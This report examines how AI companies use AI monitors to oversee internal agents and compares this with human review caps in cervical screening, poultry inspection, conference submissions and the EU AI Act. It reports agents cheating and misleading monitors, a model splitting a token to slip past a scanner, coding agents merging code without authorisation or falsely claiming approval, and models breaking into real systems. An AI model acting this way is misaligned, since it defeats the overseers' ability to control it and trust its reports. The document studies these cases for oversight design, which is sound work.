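People used to have a clear advantage in choosing the next experiment. Anthropic tested Claude on 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken what turned out to be a detour. Each model saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the person or the model had the better idea. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best model of April 2026 won 64%. The test favours the models,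 because Anthropic chose moments when the person's decision could have been better. It also covers only the choice of the next step, not the choice of which problems to study.

If AI proposes and runs experiments faster, more of the remaining work is checking what the results mean. Wen and colleagues say the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing tests on which a higher score means real progress. Anthropic suggests that agents could make up for weaker judgement by cheaply trying a very large number of ideas. That would leave even more results to evaluate.

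Faster AI development may leave less time for checking. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, safety researchers have about half as long to examine the same amount of progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

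The estimate is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central figure of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to harder, more open-ended work. Alignment research includes much of that work, so it may be speeding up less than the development of more capable models.

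METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), outsiders can't examine the reasoning behind this because Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors.

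METR's assessment is itself an example of labor-intensive review. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks studying one question at one company, and much of the evidence still had several plausible interpretations.

### Which steps are observed and which are forecast

Researchers have observed the first two of the six steps to lost oversight in this field, at least in experiments. Agents produce many training methods, and Chen and colleagues say people could not inspect them all by rerunning them. The third step, less human examination of each result, has also begun. An AI monitor read the code for every method and decided whether the agents could run it. The monitor and the agents both ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to write a short paper on each method before seeing its results, so that people could understand it later.

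Evidence on the fourth step, bad results that pass unseen, comes only from cheating that was caught. Claude Opus 4.8 searched the records of all 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the AI monitor about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it found most of the cheating, because the agents usually revealed plans to cheat in their written reasoning, but it warns that future models may not do so.

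The last two steps are forecasts. Neither Anthropic's experiments nor the analysis by Bowkis and colleagues documents a case in which an automated researcher's wrong result weakened the checks on a released model. If this happened, a company could correct the faulty test quickly but would then have to re-examine every model and study that had relied on that test.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a way to test part of the forecast now. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would look for them with AI assistance. The share of errors the second team missed would be a first measure of how often incorrect research can pass careful review.

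## Using AI monitors to watch AI agents

In Anthropic's alignment experiments, an AI monitor read the code for every training method before the agents could run it. AI companies now monitor their other internal agents in much the same way. The monitors read everything and send people only what looks wrong, so a small team can watch thousands of agents. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) says that monitors are now the main way AI developers oversee their internal agents.

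### What Anthropic and OpenAI monitor

A monitor can check an action before it runs, which lets it block the action but slows the agent. It can also read the record afterwards, when it may be too late to prevent harm. In Claude Code's auto mode, for example, the agent edits project code without waiting, so a monitor could catch a harmful edit only afterwards. If the monitor takes ten minutes to catch it, an agent that acts every five seconds will have taken another 120 actions.

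Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that AI companies measure how well they oversee their agents. This is partly because one agent may hand dozens of tasks to others, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), gives Anthropic's own figures for August. About 30,000 agents were running at once on the company's most-used internal platform alone. Monitors covered all agent actions and blocked 0.002% of them, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week.

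People probably see very few of the blocked actions. If people reviewed every block, 50 reviews a week would mean the agents took only 2.5 million actions a week, or about 83 for each of 30,000 agents. A busy agent can take 83 actions in a few hours. Most blocks probably just make the agent try something else, as they do in auto mode.

Fifty cases a week is few enough for people to study each one closely. But people can't tell much from that number about how many harmful actions the monitors miss, since a monitor that missed all of them would send even fewer cases. A monitor can read every action, which is all that full coverage means, and still miss harmful ones.

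OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success, so it may use real tools long before its developer has finished testing it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring. The layer that uses the least compute consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it produces text. Suspicious cases go on to an AI reviewer, then to an agent that investigates, then to a longer automated investigation, and people respond to the cases that remain.

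### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day and ten of them are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If each alarm takes 5 minutes to review, the company needs about 834 hours of review a day, or about 104 people working eight-hour days.

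| Actions per day | Harmless actions flagged | False alarms per day | True alarms per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 10,000 | 9 | about 104 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | about 11 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 10,000 | 90 | about 105 |
| 10 million | 0.01% | 1,000 | 90 | about 11 |

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% reduces the team to about 11, but if volume then grows tenfold, the company needs about 105 people again. To keep the team small, its engineers have to cut the false-alarm rate as fast as the number of actions grows. The figures also assume reviewers are always busy. At 80% utilisation, which would keep delays short, the first row needs 130 people instead of 104.

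False alarms also make reviewers worse at recognising real alerts, because people tend to miss what they rarely see. In the first row, only about one alert in 1,100 is real, so a reviewer who handles 96 alerts a day would see a real one roughly every 12 working days. If reviewers recognised half of the real alerts, the company would stop four or five of the ten harmful actions, even though its monitor had flagged nine. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, each reviewer would see a real alert almost every day.

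The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how common bad behaviour is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used an AI judge to look for bad behaviour in about 8,600 coding sessions. In a public collection, the judge found that agents had severely weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions. Some merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved it. The judge found no such cases in sessions from Transluce, the organisation that ran the study. If 20 of 1,000 sessions were bad, the monitor in the example would raise 18 true alarms and about 10 false ones. Nearly two-thirds of its alerts would be real, so reviewers could take them seriously.

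Anthropic has measured error rates close to those in the first row, though for a different task. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Claude rates its own conversations for signs that a user wants help with something harmful. After each reply, a short instruction asks Claude for a verdict, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of those with high priority.

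Adding a second monitor can greatly reduce the work left for people. Suppose it reads only the 10,009 alerts in the first row, and passes on 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. People then receive about 508 alerts, enough work for five or six reviewers. But the two monitors together catch only about eight of the ten harmful actions, because each added monitor can discard true alerts along with false ones. The workload also falls less if both monitors make the same mistakes.

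Another way to save human time is to block suspicious actions and let the agent try again. An honest agent will usually find a safer method, but one that keeps pursuing a forbidden goal gets several chances to evade the monitor. If a monitor misses 10% of harmful attempts and its errors are independent, it has a 27% chance of missing at least one of three attempts. Auto mode's limit on repeated blocks reduces this risk, but a harmful action could still get through before the agent reaches the limit.

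### Harm spread over several steps

Agents can also cause harm through a series of actions that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked its first attempt because the command contained an authentication token, which is text that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them when the program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token.

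OpenAI paused internal access to the model after incidents like this and built a monitor that reads the whole session. The monitor can pause the agent and prompt the user to review the session. OpenAI restored limited access after testing the new safeguards, and reported in July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

Reading whole sessions makes each alert slower to review, because a person may need to understand hours of work to judge the final step. If each review took 30 minutes instead of 5, the 1,009 alerts in the second row would need about 63 reviewers instead of 11. OpenAI says it made the first version of its monitor cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less without weakening the safeguards. Such tuning may well be possible, but a company under throughput pressure has a strong incentive to believe it has succeeded.

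### Errors that monitors share with agents

Developers often build a monitor from the same model as the agent it watches, or from a closely related one. Agents often do harm because they have misjudged the situation, and a monitor with the same training and information may misjudge it too. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions planted to test it, but shares the agent's misjudgement in six of the ten harmful actions that occur in real use. It would catch at most four of those ten.

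Such an error could have occurred in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. In four incidents the company disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. A monitor that trusted the same instructions could easily have judged the attacks harmless. A fixed rule blocking every connection outside the test network would have applied regardless of what the agent or the monitor had been told.

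AI was still essential for searching the records afterwards. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to identify the four evaluations, all built by one outside partner (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). At one minute per transcript, people would have needed about eight million hours to read them all.

Using the same model as both agent and monitor is less of a problem when the agent knowingly breaks a rule and writes down what it is doing. OpenAI's model wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was trying to get around the scanner. Another copy could probably have recognised this if asked only whether the agent was evading a safeguard. Using the same model for both roles is more dangerous if the model is scheming, because the copy used as the monitor might deliberately let harmful actions pass.

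An older, weaker model is less likely to be capable of such deception, but it may also miss more. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) compared three generations of OpenAI models as judges of ChatGPT's behaviour and found that the more capable ones balanced missed problems against false alarms better. The models judged replies in conversations, and the test contained more bad behaviour than normal use does, so the result is only indirect evidence about agents. Companies can partly avoid the choice by using both a strong monitor and an older one, or a model from another company, as some do for code review.

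### Reading an agent's reasoning and internal activity

Many monitors read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. The reasoning is useful only while it reflects what the agent is trying to do. If developers penalise a model in training whenever its reasoning reveals a bad plan, the model may learn to carry out such plans without writing them down. Developers therefore have to be careful about using a monitor's verdicts in training, even though it would look like progress if the agent stopped triggering alarms.

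The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for "monitorability", or how well monitors can catch a misbehaving system. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical practice. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. A monitor that works on this year's agents may therefore work less well on next year's.

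Interpretability research, which tries to understand a model from its internal activity, could give monitors evidence that is harder for an agent to fake than written reasoning. OpenAI's activation probes use such evidence, and Anthropic also runs monitors based on interpretability tools. But in December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team did not consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These tools can still help as one layer among several, especially if they catch cases that text-reading monitors miss.

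### Measuring what a monitor misses

People can count false alarms by reviewing alerts, but a missed harmful action produces no alert to review. Random checks don't help much either when harmful actions are very rare. In the example with one million actions a day, the monitor misses one harmful action daily. If reviewers also checked 1,000 random unflagged actions every day, the work would take about 83 hours a day, and they would have only about a 31% chance of finding even one missed action in a year.

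Planting harmful actions gives an answer much sooner. If a monitor catches all of 300 planted harmful actions, its owner can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of similar actions. But a real agent may do something that nobody thought to plant, and the estimate may not apply to that.

Recorded incidents make more realistic tests. OpenAI added the new monitor and replayed a small set of sessions in which its long-running model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other running machines and tried, without good reason, to reach some that belonged to other employees. A stricter reviewer might have rated that as more serious. The test is also limited because the model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, and the set contains only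 incidents that somebody had already noticed.

Comparing two monitors can reveal cases that only one of them caught, but not cases that both missed. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude's self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier flagged. If that classifier found 80 of 100 harmful conversations, self-assessment would have caught about 62 of those 80, and the comparison would leave out the other 20. Self-assessment may have caught some of those 20, since it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Companies learn most by running different methods and investigating the cases where the methods disagree.

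### Who checks the monitor

A company that tests its own monitor has a reason not to search thoroughly for misses, because finding more would mean more alerts and more reviewers, as it did for U.S. Bank. Even an honest test may cover less than readers assume. In April 2026, Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) to clarify that its attempts to defeat the monitoring had covered one key component, not the full system.

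Outsiders can find problems that a company's own staff overlook, provided they get enough access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. METR had much narrower access to Anthropic for its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based entirely on the company's own report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither.

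monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use, would detect an agent acting outside its developer's control, and can themselves be trusted. Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation behind the proposal, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. It would benefit if the idea spread, but the separation of claims is useful whoever does the testing. A monitor can cover every action and still miss most harmful ones, or detect nearly all planted errors and still fail to report a copy of itself.

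Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify figures such as the share of actions covered. Park notes that outsiders would also need published detection rates on known misbehaviour and independent attempts to defeat the monitors. Without a detection rate, the reported 50 reviews a week could mean either that Anthropic's agents rarely misbehave or that its monitors miss most misbehaviour.

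### When monitors extend human oversight and when they replace it

Monitors extend human oversight when they point reviewers to harmful actions they would otherwise have missed. The reviewers still need enough time and authority, and someone has to test the monitors often enough to know roughly what they miss, because reviewers who see only the alerts cannot see this. The search of 481 million transcripts clearly extended human oversight, since nobody could have read them all and people could investigate the few cases it found.

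Monitors replace human oversight when their verdicts are final for almost every action and nobody independently checks how accurate they are. People may still review the few alerts that reach them, but this protects against false alarms more than against missed harm. A company can test whether this has happened by making a monitor ignore a few planted harmful actions and seeing whether anyone notices.

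Replacing human reviewers with an automated monitor can still make an agent safer. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the automated check blocked most of the dangerous commands, while the human testers let most of them through. Asking people to approve routine commands had therefore offered little protection. The case for replacement is much weaker for decisions such as whether a new model is safe to release, where there are few past failures to test a monitor on and a mistake may be impossible to undo.

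A company can also move from extending oversight to replacing it without changing its official process. If the number of actions grows tenfold and the number of alerts stays the same, the monitor may have become ten times as precise, or someone may have raised its threshold until there were only as many alerts as the staff could review, as U.S. Bank did. The reviewers' workload would be the same either way, so the company would have to repeat its tests with planted actions to find out which had happened.

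## Rules that tie the volume of work to the capacity to review it

When a company adjusts its monitors to raise only as many alerts as its staff can review, the remaining actions go ahead unchecked. Some older rules instead hold work back until someone has time to examine it. The most developed of these is the US limit on how many cervical smears a reviewer may read, which was introduced because reviewers were overloaded.

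### The limit on cervical smears

A cervical smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the neck of the womb. A cytotechnologist searches a slide of the sample under a microscope for abnormal cells, which may be a handful among many thousands. Most slides are normal, and usually nobody else looks at a slide the cytotechnologist calls negative.

In 1987 the journalist Walt Bogdanich reported in The Wall Street Journal that overworked screeners at some high-volume laboratories, often paid by the slide, were missing cancers. The next year Congress passed a law that required the health department to limit the number of slides each person could screen. In 1995 prosecutors in Milwaukee charged a laboratory with reckless homicide over the smears of two women who had died of cervical cancer.

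The resulting federal rule, 42 CFR 493.1274, allows one person to screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no fewer than eight hours of work. That gives an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine 50. The limit covers all of a person's jobs combined, so a screener who reads 100 slides at one job cannot read more at a second job within the same 24 hours.

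Within this ceiling, the laboratory's technical supervisor, usually a pathologist, must set a limit for each screener based on that person's measured performance, and reassess it at least every six months. Roberson (2012), in a comment to a federal advisory committee, quotes the rule as prohibiting laboratories from using 100 slides as "an individual's performance target". States can set stricter limits. In August, New York's Wadsworth Center (2026) published draft standards with a formula that uses 80 slides instead of 100, or six minutes per slide, and counts only the hours a person spends examining slides.

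Supervisors can measure performance because the rule also requires a second reading of at least 10% of the slides each laboratory calls negative. They choose some at random and some from patients at higher risk. Suppose a screener calls 9,000 slides negative in six months and 1% of them are abnormal. A second reading of 900 would find about nine missed abnormal slides, enough for a rough estimate of that screener's error rate. Earlier standards from the Wadsworth Center (2016) count second readings towards the reader's workload, so a laboratory can't check its screeners by overloading its supervisors. Screeners also take a yearly test on slides with known diagnoses, which serves the same purpose as planting errors among real cases.

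Nobody can tell whether a screener went over the limit unless the laboratory records how many slides they examined and for how many hours. In a *Statement of Deficiencies* (2024), government inspectors cited a laboratory that lacked proper procedures for keeping these records and for reducing the limit on short days.

It is hard to measure how much the cap itself has improved accuracy, because the second readings and other new quality controls took effect at the same time and could account for any improvement. A cap also doesn't help when the doctor misses the affected area and the sample therefore contains no abnormal cells.

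### When computers help to screen

Evidence on workload and accuracy is more direct for computer-assisted screening. In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an imaging system that scans each slide and directs the screener to 22 places on it. If those look normal, the screener can skip the rest of the slide. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that the FDA limited screeners to 200 slides a day with this system and 170 with a competitor that followed about five years later.

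The higher figure of 200 slides a day applies only if the screener checks just the selected places on every slide, though a laboratory could easily misread it as covering slides of any kind. In 2010 the agency that enforces the cytology rule clarified how to count slides. A slide checked only in the selected places counts as half, a full manual search counts as one, and a slide that gets both counts as one and a half. The daily total must not exceed 100. If one slide in five needs both and the rest need only the selected places checked, the average slide counts as 0.7 and the maximum is about 143 a day.

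Even that may be too many. A small study by Elsheikh and colleagues (2010) found that increasing cytotechnologists' workload above 100 slides a day with the ThinPrep imaging system significantly reduced screening accuracy. In 2013 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories using such systems average no more than 70 slides a day per screener, about a third of the FDA's original figure.

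Roberson asked regulators to leave room for new technology, since the 100-slide limit predates automated screening. The request is fair, because a machine that finds the suspicious cells saves time. But when the FDA set its limit, it assumed that people could use all of the time saved to read more slides, and later evidence suggests that they could not do so without missing more.

### Poultry line speed

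American law requires a government inspector to examine every chicken carcass a plant processes. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, therefore limits how fast birds may pass the inspectors. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026) describes two ways of organising the work and proposes to raise the speed limit for the newer one.

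| System | Birds per minute | Inspectors on the line | Time per bird for each inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older streamlined system | 140 | 4 | 1.7 seconds |
| New system, current limit | 140 | 1 | 0.43 seconds |
| New system, proposed limit | 175 | 1 | 0.34 seconds |

Under the older system, inspectors find the defects and tell plant employees what to trim or throw away. Under the newer one, which dates from 2014, employees sort, wash and trim the birds first, and the inspector looks at the ones they pass. FSIS argues that these birds are more likely to be sound, so each takes less time to inspect. But when defects are rarer, inspectors are also more likely to miss them.

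FSIS first proposed 175 birds a minute in 2012, but settled on 140 after public comments and exempted 20 plants that had tested the faster speed. It offered exemptions to more plants from 2018. By 2024, while the general limit was still 140, exempt plants produced 33% of the country's young chickens. In March 2025 the department stopped requiring these plants to submit data on worker safety, and in February 2026 it proposed 175 for every plant under the new system. It also asked whether to go higher, since most EU countries set no fixed limit and rely on veterinary authorities to judge each plant. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) describes a companion proposal to remove the maximum line speed for pigs in plants under a similar system.

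The main evidence supporting the speed increase is a peer-reviewed study of 97 plants in 2018 and 2019, which found no significant increase in Salmonella or in recorded violations of food safety rules at plants with exemptions. This is reassuring about hygiene but weak evidence about inspection. Inspectors watching the line can't see Salmonella at any speed. They also record the violations, so if speed made them miss more, recorded violations could fall. Plants needed a good Salmonella record to get an exemption, and several exempt plants ran at 140 to 160 birds a minute instead of 175. A direct test would put carcasses with known defects on the line and count how many the inspector catches at each speed.

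To check what gets past the line inspector, other FSIS inspectors take ten birds at a time and examine them away from the line. At 175 birds a minute, the line processes ten birds in about three and a half seconds.

The National Chicken Council (2026), which represents the industry, supports faster lines and describes sorting carcasses as low-value work that keeps inspectors from more useful food safety checks. Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026) opposes faster lines, as does a researcher at the Johns Hopkins Center for a Livable Future (2026), who expects them to injure workers and endanger consumers. An FSIS-commissioned study found that 40% of workers had work-related pain, but that the risk depended on how many pieces each person handled per minute, not on line speed. A plant can speed up its line without raising that rate by adding workers, but the new inspection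 system doesn't add inspectors in the same way.

The rule still lets the inspector in charge slow the line if the plant loses control of contamination, or if the condition of the flock or the way the birds arrive makes proper inspection impossible. Few reviewers of AI actions have a similar power. Slowing the line immediately costs the plant money. In its middle estimate, FSIS puts the benefits of faster lines at $386 million a year and the costs at $202 million, so an inspector who slows a line can expect the plant to object.

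### STOC's five papers per author

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, limited each author to five submissions for its 2027 edition. The conference's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and that a flood of submissions would make meaningful discussion impossible.

STOC's two previous editions each received about 800 papers, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. In early November STOC listed 1,665 submissions. If every paper needs three reviews, each of the 99 programme committee members is responsible for about 50. With 800 papers, the same committee would have about 24 each. Members can pass some reviews to outside experts, but those experts face the same increase in submissions at other conferences.

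The limit failed to hold the total down because it applies to each author, and the number of authors can grow. A thousand people who each wrote alone could submit 5,000 papers without breaking the rule. The limit may still have stopped a few people from submitting dozens each, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. To limit submissions from newcomers, ICLR, a machine-learning conference, allows 20 papers per author but only one from anyone who has never published at a major conference in the field. Its submissions still tripled to 60,000, according to STOC.

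STOC's other rules may do more, because they make each submission take the author some effort. Papers are public and carry their authors' names, and every listed author must be human. Authors must also record a 20 to 30 minute video explaining the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video by 16 November counts as withdrawn, so the final number of submissions may be lower than 1,665. Watching every video would take the committee roughly 700 hours, but reviewers can skip them. They may also reject a paper for a poor talk alone, without checking its proofs. This saves time but risks rejecting a good result because the speaker was poor.

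### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. They would not cover most of the cases described so far, because the Act excludes military systems and does not generally classify coding agents as high-risk.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the two main articles on human oversight. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,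 authority and support.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 limits how many cases a person may review or sets a minimum time for each. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. Article 14 sets a staffing number only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities.

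A regulator could still argue that an overseer with five seconds per case lacks the "necessary support", but it would have to prove this separately for each system. A laboratory inspector only has to divide the number of slides examined by the hours spent examining them.

The Act also requires providers to describe oversight measures in their instructions for use, and deployers must follow those instructions. A provider could therefore set a maximum number of cases per reviewer per hour, much as the makers of slide-imaging systems state a workload limit in their product documents. Few providers will want to, because a limit makes their product more expensive to use. The FDA imposed its limits when it approved the imaging systems, but Articles 14 and 26 do not require European regulators to do the same.

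These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. All but one of the standards for high-risk systems were unfinished then, so the rest could still include a workload limit.

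### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

The EDPS warns that rules based on simple assumptions about human oversight can leave organisations with unclear duties. In its briefing, which is not legal guidance, it says that a person can handle an unexpected situation only with enough time to react and an interface that helps them step in, but it does not specify how much time is enough.

Giving reviewers more time may also not be enough. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. A daily cap on mammograms would have given them more time for each one, but might not have made them more likely to question the AI's suggestions.

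In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that most rely on people to judge an algorithm's advice and correct its mistakes, which research suggests they cannot do reliably. The policies also do harm, because an agency can adopt a flawed system on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails. Without the promise of oversight, the agency might have had to fix the system or do without it.

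Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the use and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would have a chance to review both. One objection is that imperfect oversight may still prevent some harm, and that demanding proof could delay systems that are better than the officials they assist. This is a good reason to require a modest test instead of conclusive proof, but a trial with planted errors can take only a few days, so it doesn't justify accepting oversight that nobody has tested.

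A numerical cap can also create false confidence. A laboratory that keeps every screener at 99 slides complies with the federal ceiling even if some screeners read poorly after 60. The individual limits address this if the supervisor is willing to lower them.

### What makes a cap workable

| Rule | What it counts | Time per unit | How anyone measures misses | Who can hold back the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
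| Cervical smears | Slides | 4.8 minutes on average at the ceiling | Second reading of 10% of negative slides, yearly tests | The laboratory's supervisor |
| Poultry | Birds | 0.43 seconds at the current limit | Ten-bird checks away from the line | A government inspector |
| STOC 2027 | Papers per author | Varies widely | No measure in the rules | The programme committee |
| EU AI Act | Nothing | None set | No measure in Articles 14 and 26 | The overseer, who can stop the system |

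A cap needs a unit that people can't easily redefine. Birds work as a unit, but a programmer can split one code change into five or combine five into one. A limit on changes per reviewer would encourage large changes, which are harder to review. Regulators can weight units by the work they involve, as they do with half-slides in computer-assisted screening, but somebody has to keep the weights up to date.

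Regulators also need to know roughly how long a proper review takes. Slides are similar enough for an average to be useful, but a mathematical proof may take an hour or a month to check. A limit on the number of papers therefore protects reviewers less than a limit on hours of review would.

A workload limit has to be based on evidence of how much reviewers miss, or it will gradually become whatever suits the industry. Cytology has the best arrangement of the four because second readings produce an error rate for each screener. Poultry regulators have years of data, but it is mostly about contamination, so they can't easily tell whether a faster line makes inspectors miss more.

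Someone must be able to hold the work back and have little to lose by doing so. A poultry inspector works for the government, but a laboratory supervisor works for the business that earns money from each slide, so the cytology rule also needs outside inspectors and records they can check.

A cap must apply to the work itself. When a screener reaches 100 slides, the next slide waits or goes to a colleague, and the laboratory can see that it needs more staff. U.S. Bank capped its alerts but not its payments, so payments went through without review and the staff shortage was hidden. A cap on the work can mean that a woman with cancer gets her result later. A legal limit at least applies to every laboratory, so a careful one doesn't lose business to a rival whose screeners each read 200 slides a day. An organisation that limits its volume voluntarily can lose business this way.

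## Should oversight capacity limit deployment?

The cytology rule limits how many slides one person may read. An equivalent rule for AI agents would limit how many actions an organisation's agents may take, based on the reviewers the organisation has.

### The capacity formula

permitted actions per hour = (reviewers × 60 / minutes per review) × maximum utilisation / share escalated

Suppose an organisation has 20 reviewers on duty, each review takes 6 minutes, reviewers may spend at most 80% of their time on reviews, and the monitors escalate 2% of actions. The team could complete 200 reviews an hour if it never stopped, or 160 within the 80% limit. If those 160 reviews are 2% of all actions, the agents may take 8,000 actions an hour. Each additional reviewer allows another 400. If each review took half an hour because reviewers had to read a long record of an agent's work, the limit would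 fall to 1,600 actions an hour.

The 80% figure is a choice. In the simplest queueing model, when 20 reviewers share one queue at 80% utilisation, a case waits about 23 seconds on average, far less than it would with a single reviewer. At 95% the wait is about four and a half minutes. A large team could therefore work near full capacity without long delays, but it would have little time left for breaks, unusually hard cases or a sudden rise in alerts.

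When the agents reach the limit, the organisation has to slow them down or add reviewers, but it could also raise the limit by making its monitors less sensitive. If the monitors escalated 0.2% of actions instead of 2%, the formula would permit 80,000 actions an hour with no additional review. A better monitor that raised fewer false alarms would produce the same figure, so the rule also needs a measure of how many harmful actions get through.

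### Planted tests

Planting known harmful actions among real ones is a way to measure this. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

The tester should insert test actions before the monitor reads them, because an action placed directly in the reviewers' queue tests only the reviewers. Neither the reviewers nor the agents' operators should know which actions are tests. A separate block must prevent each test action from taking effect if everyone approves it. If the organisation plants 30 test actions a day and stops 270 of the first 300, its measured miss rate is 10%, and the true rate for actions of that kind is probably between 7% and 14%.

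The miss rate gives a second limit:

permitted actions per hour = tolerated misses per hour / (harmful share × miss rate)

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and the organisation is willing to miss about two harmful actions a day (0.08 an hour). The lower of the two limits applies.

| Monitor | Share escalated | Limit from review capacity | Miss rate | Limit from misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
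| Original | 2% | 8,000 | 10% | 8,000 |
| Less sensitive | 0.2% | 80,000 | 50% | 1,600 |
| Better | 0.2% | 80,000 | 1% | 80,000 |

The organisation would have to cut its agents' output by four-fifths with the less sensitive monitor, but could raise it tenfold with the better one. A company could no longer gain by setting its monitor to raise fewer alerts, but it would still benefit from improving the monitor.

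The harmful share is the least certain number in this calculation. An organisation can estimate it from past incidents and random checks, but both miss harm that nobody recognises. If the true share were one in 1,000, every limit in the last column would be ten times too high. The organisation also needs to add cases from real incidents to the test set regularly.

An organisation that runs its own tests can make them easy. Outsiders could instead write the tests, or at least choose them from a larger set, and report the results to a regulator.

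### Proposals to limit the volume of work

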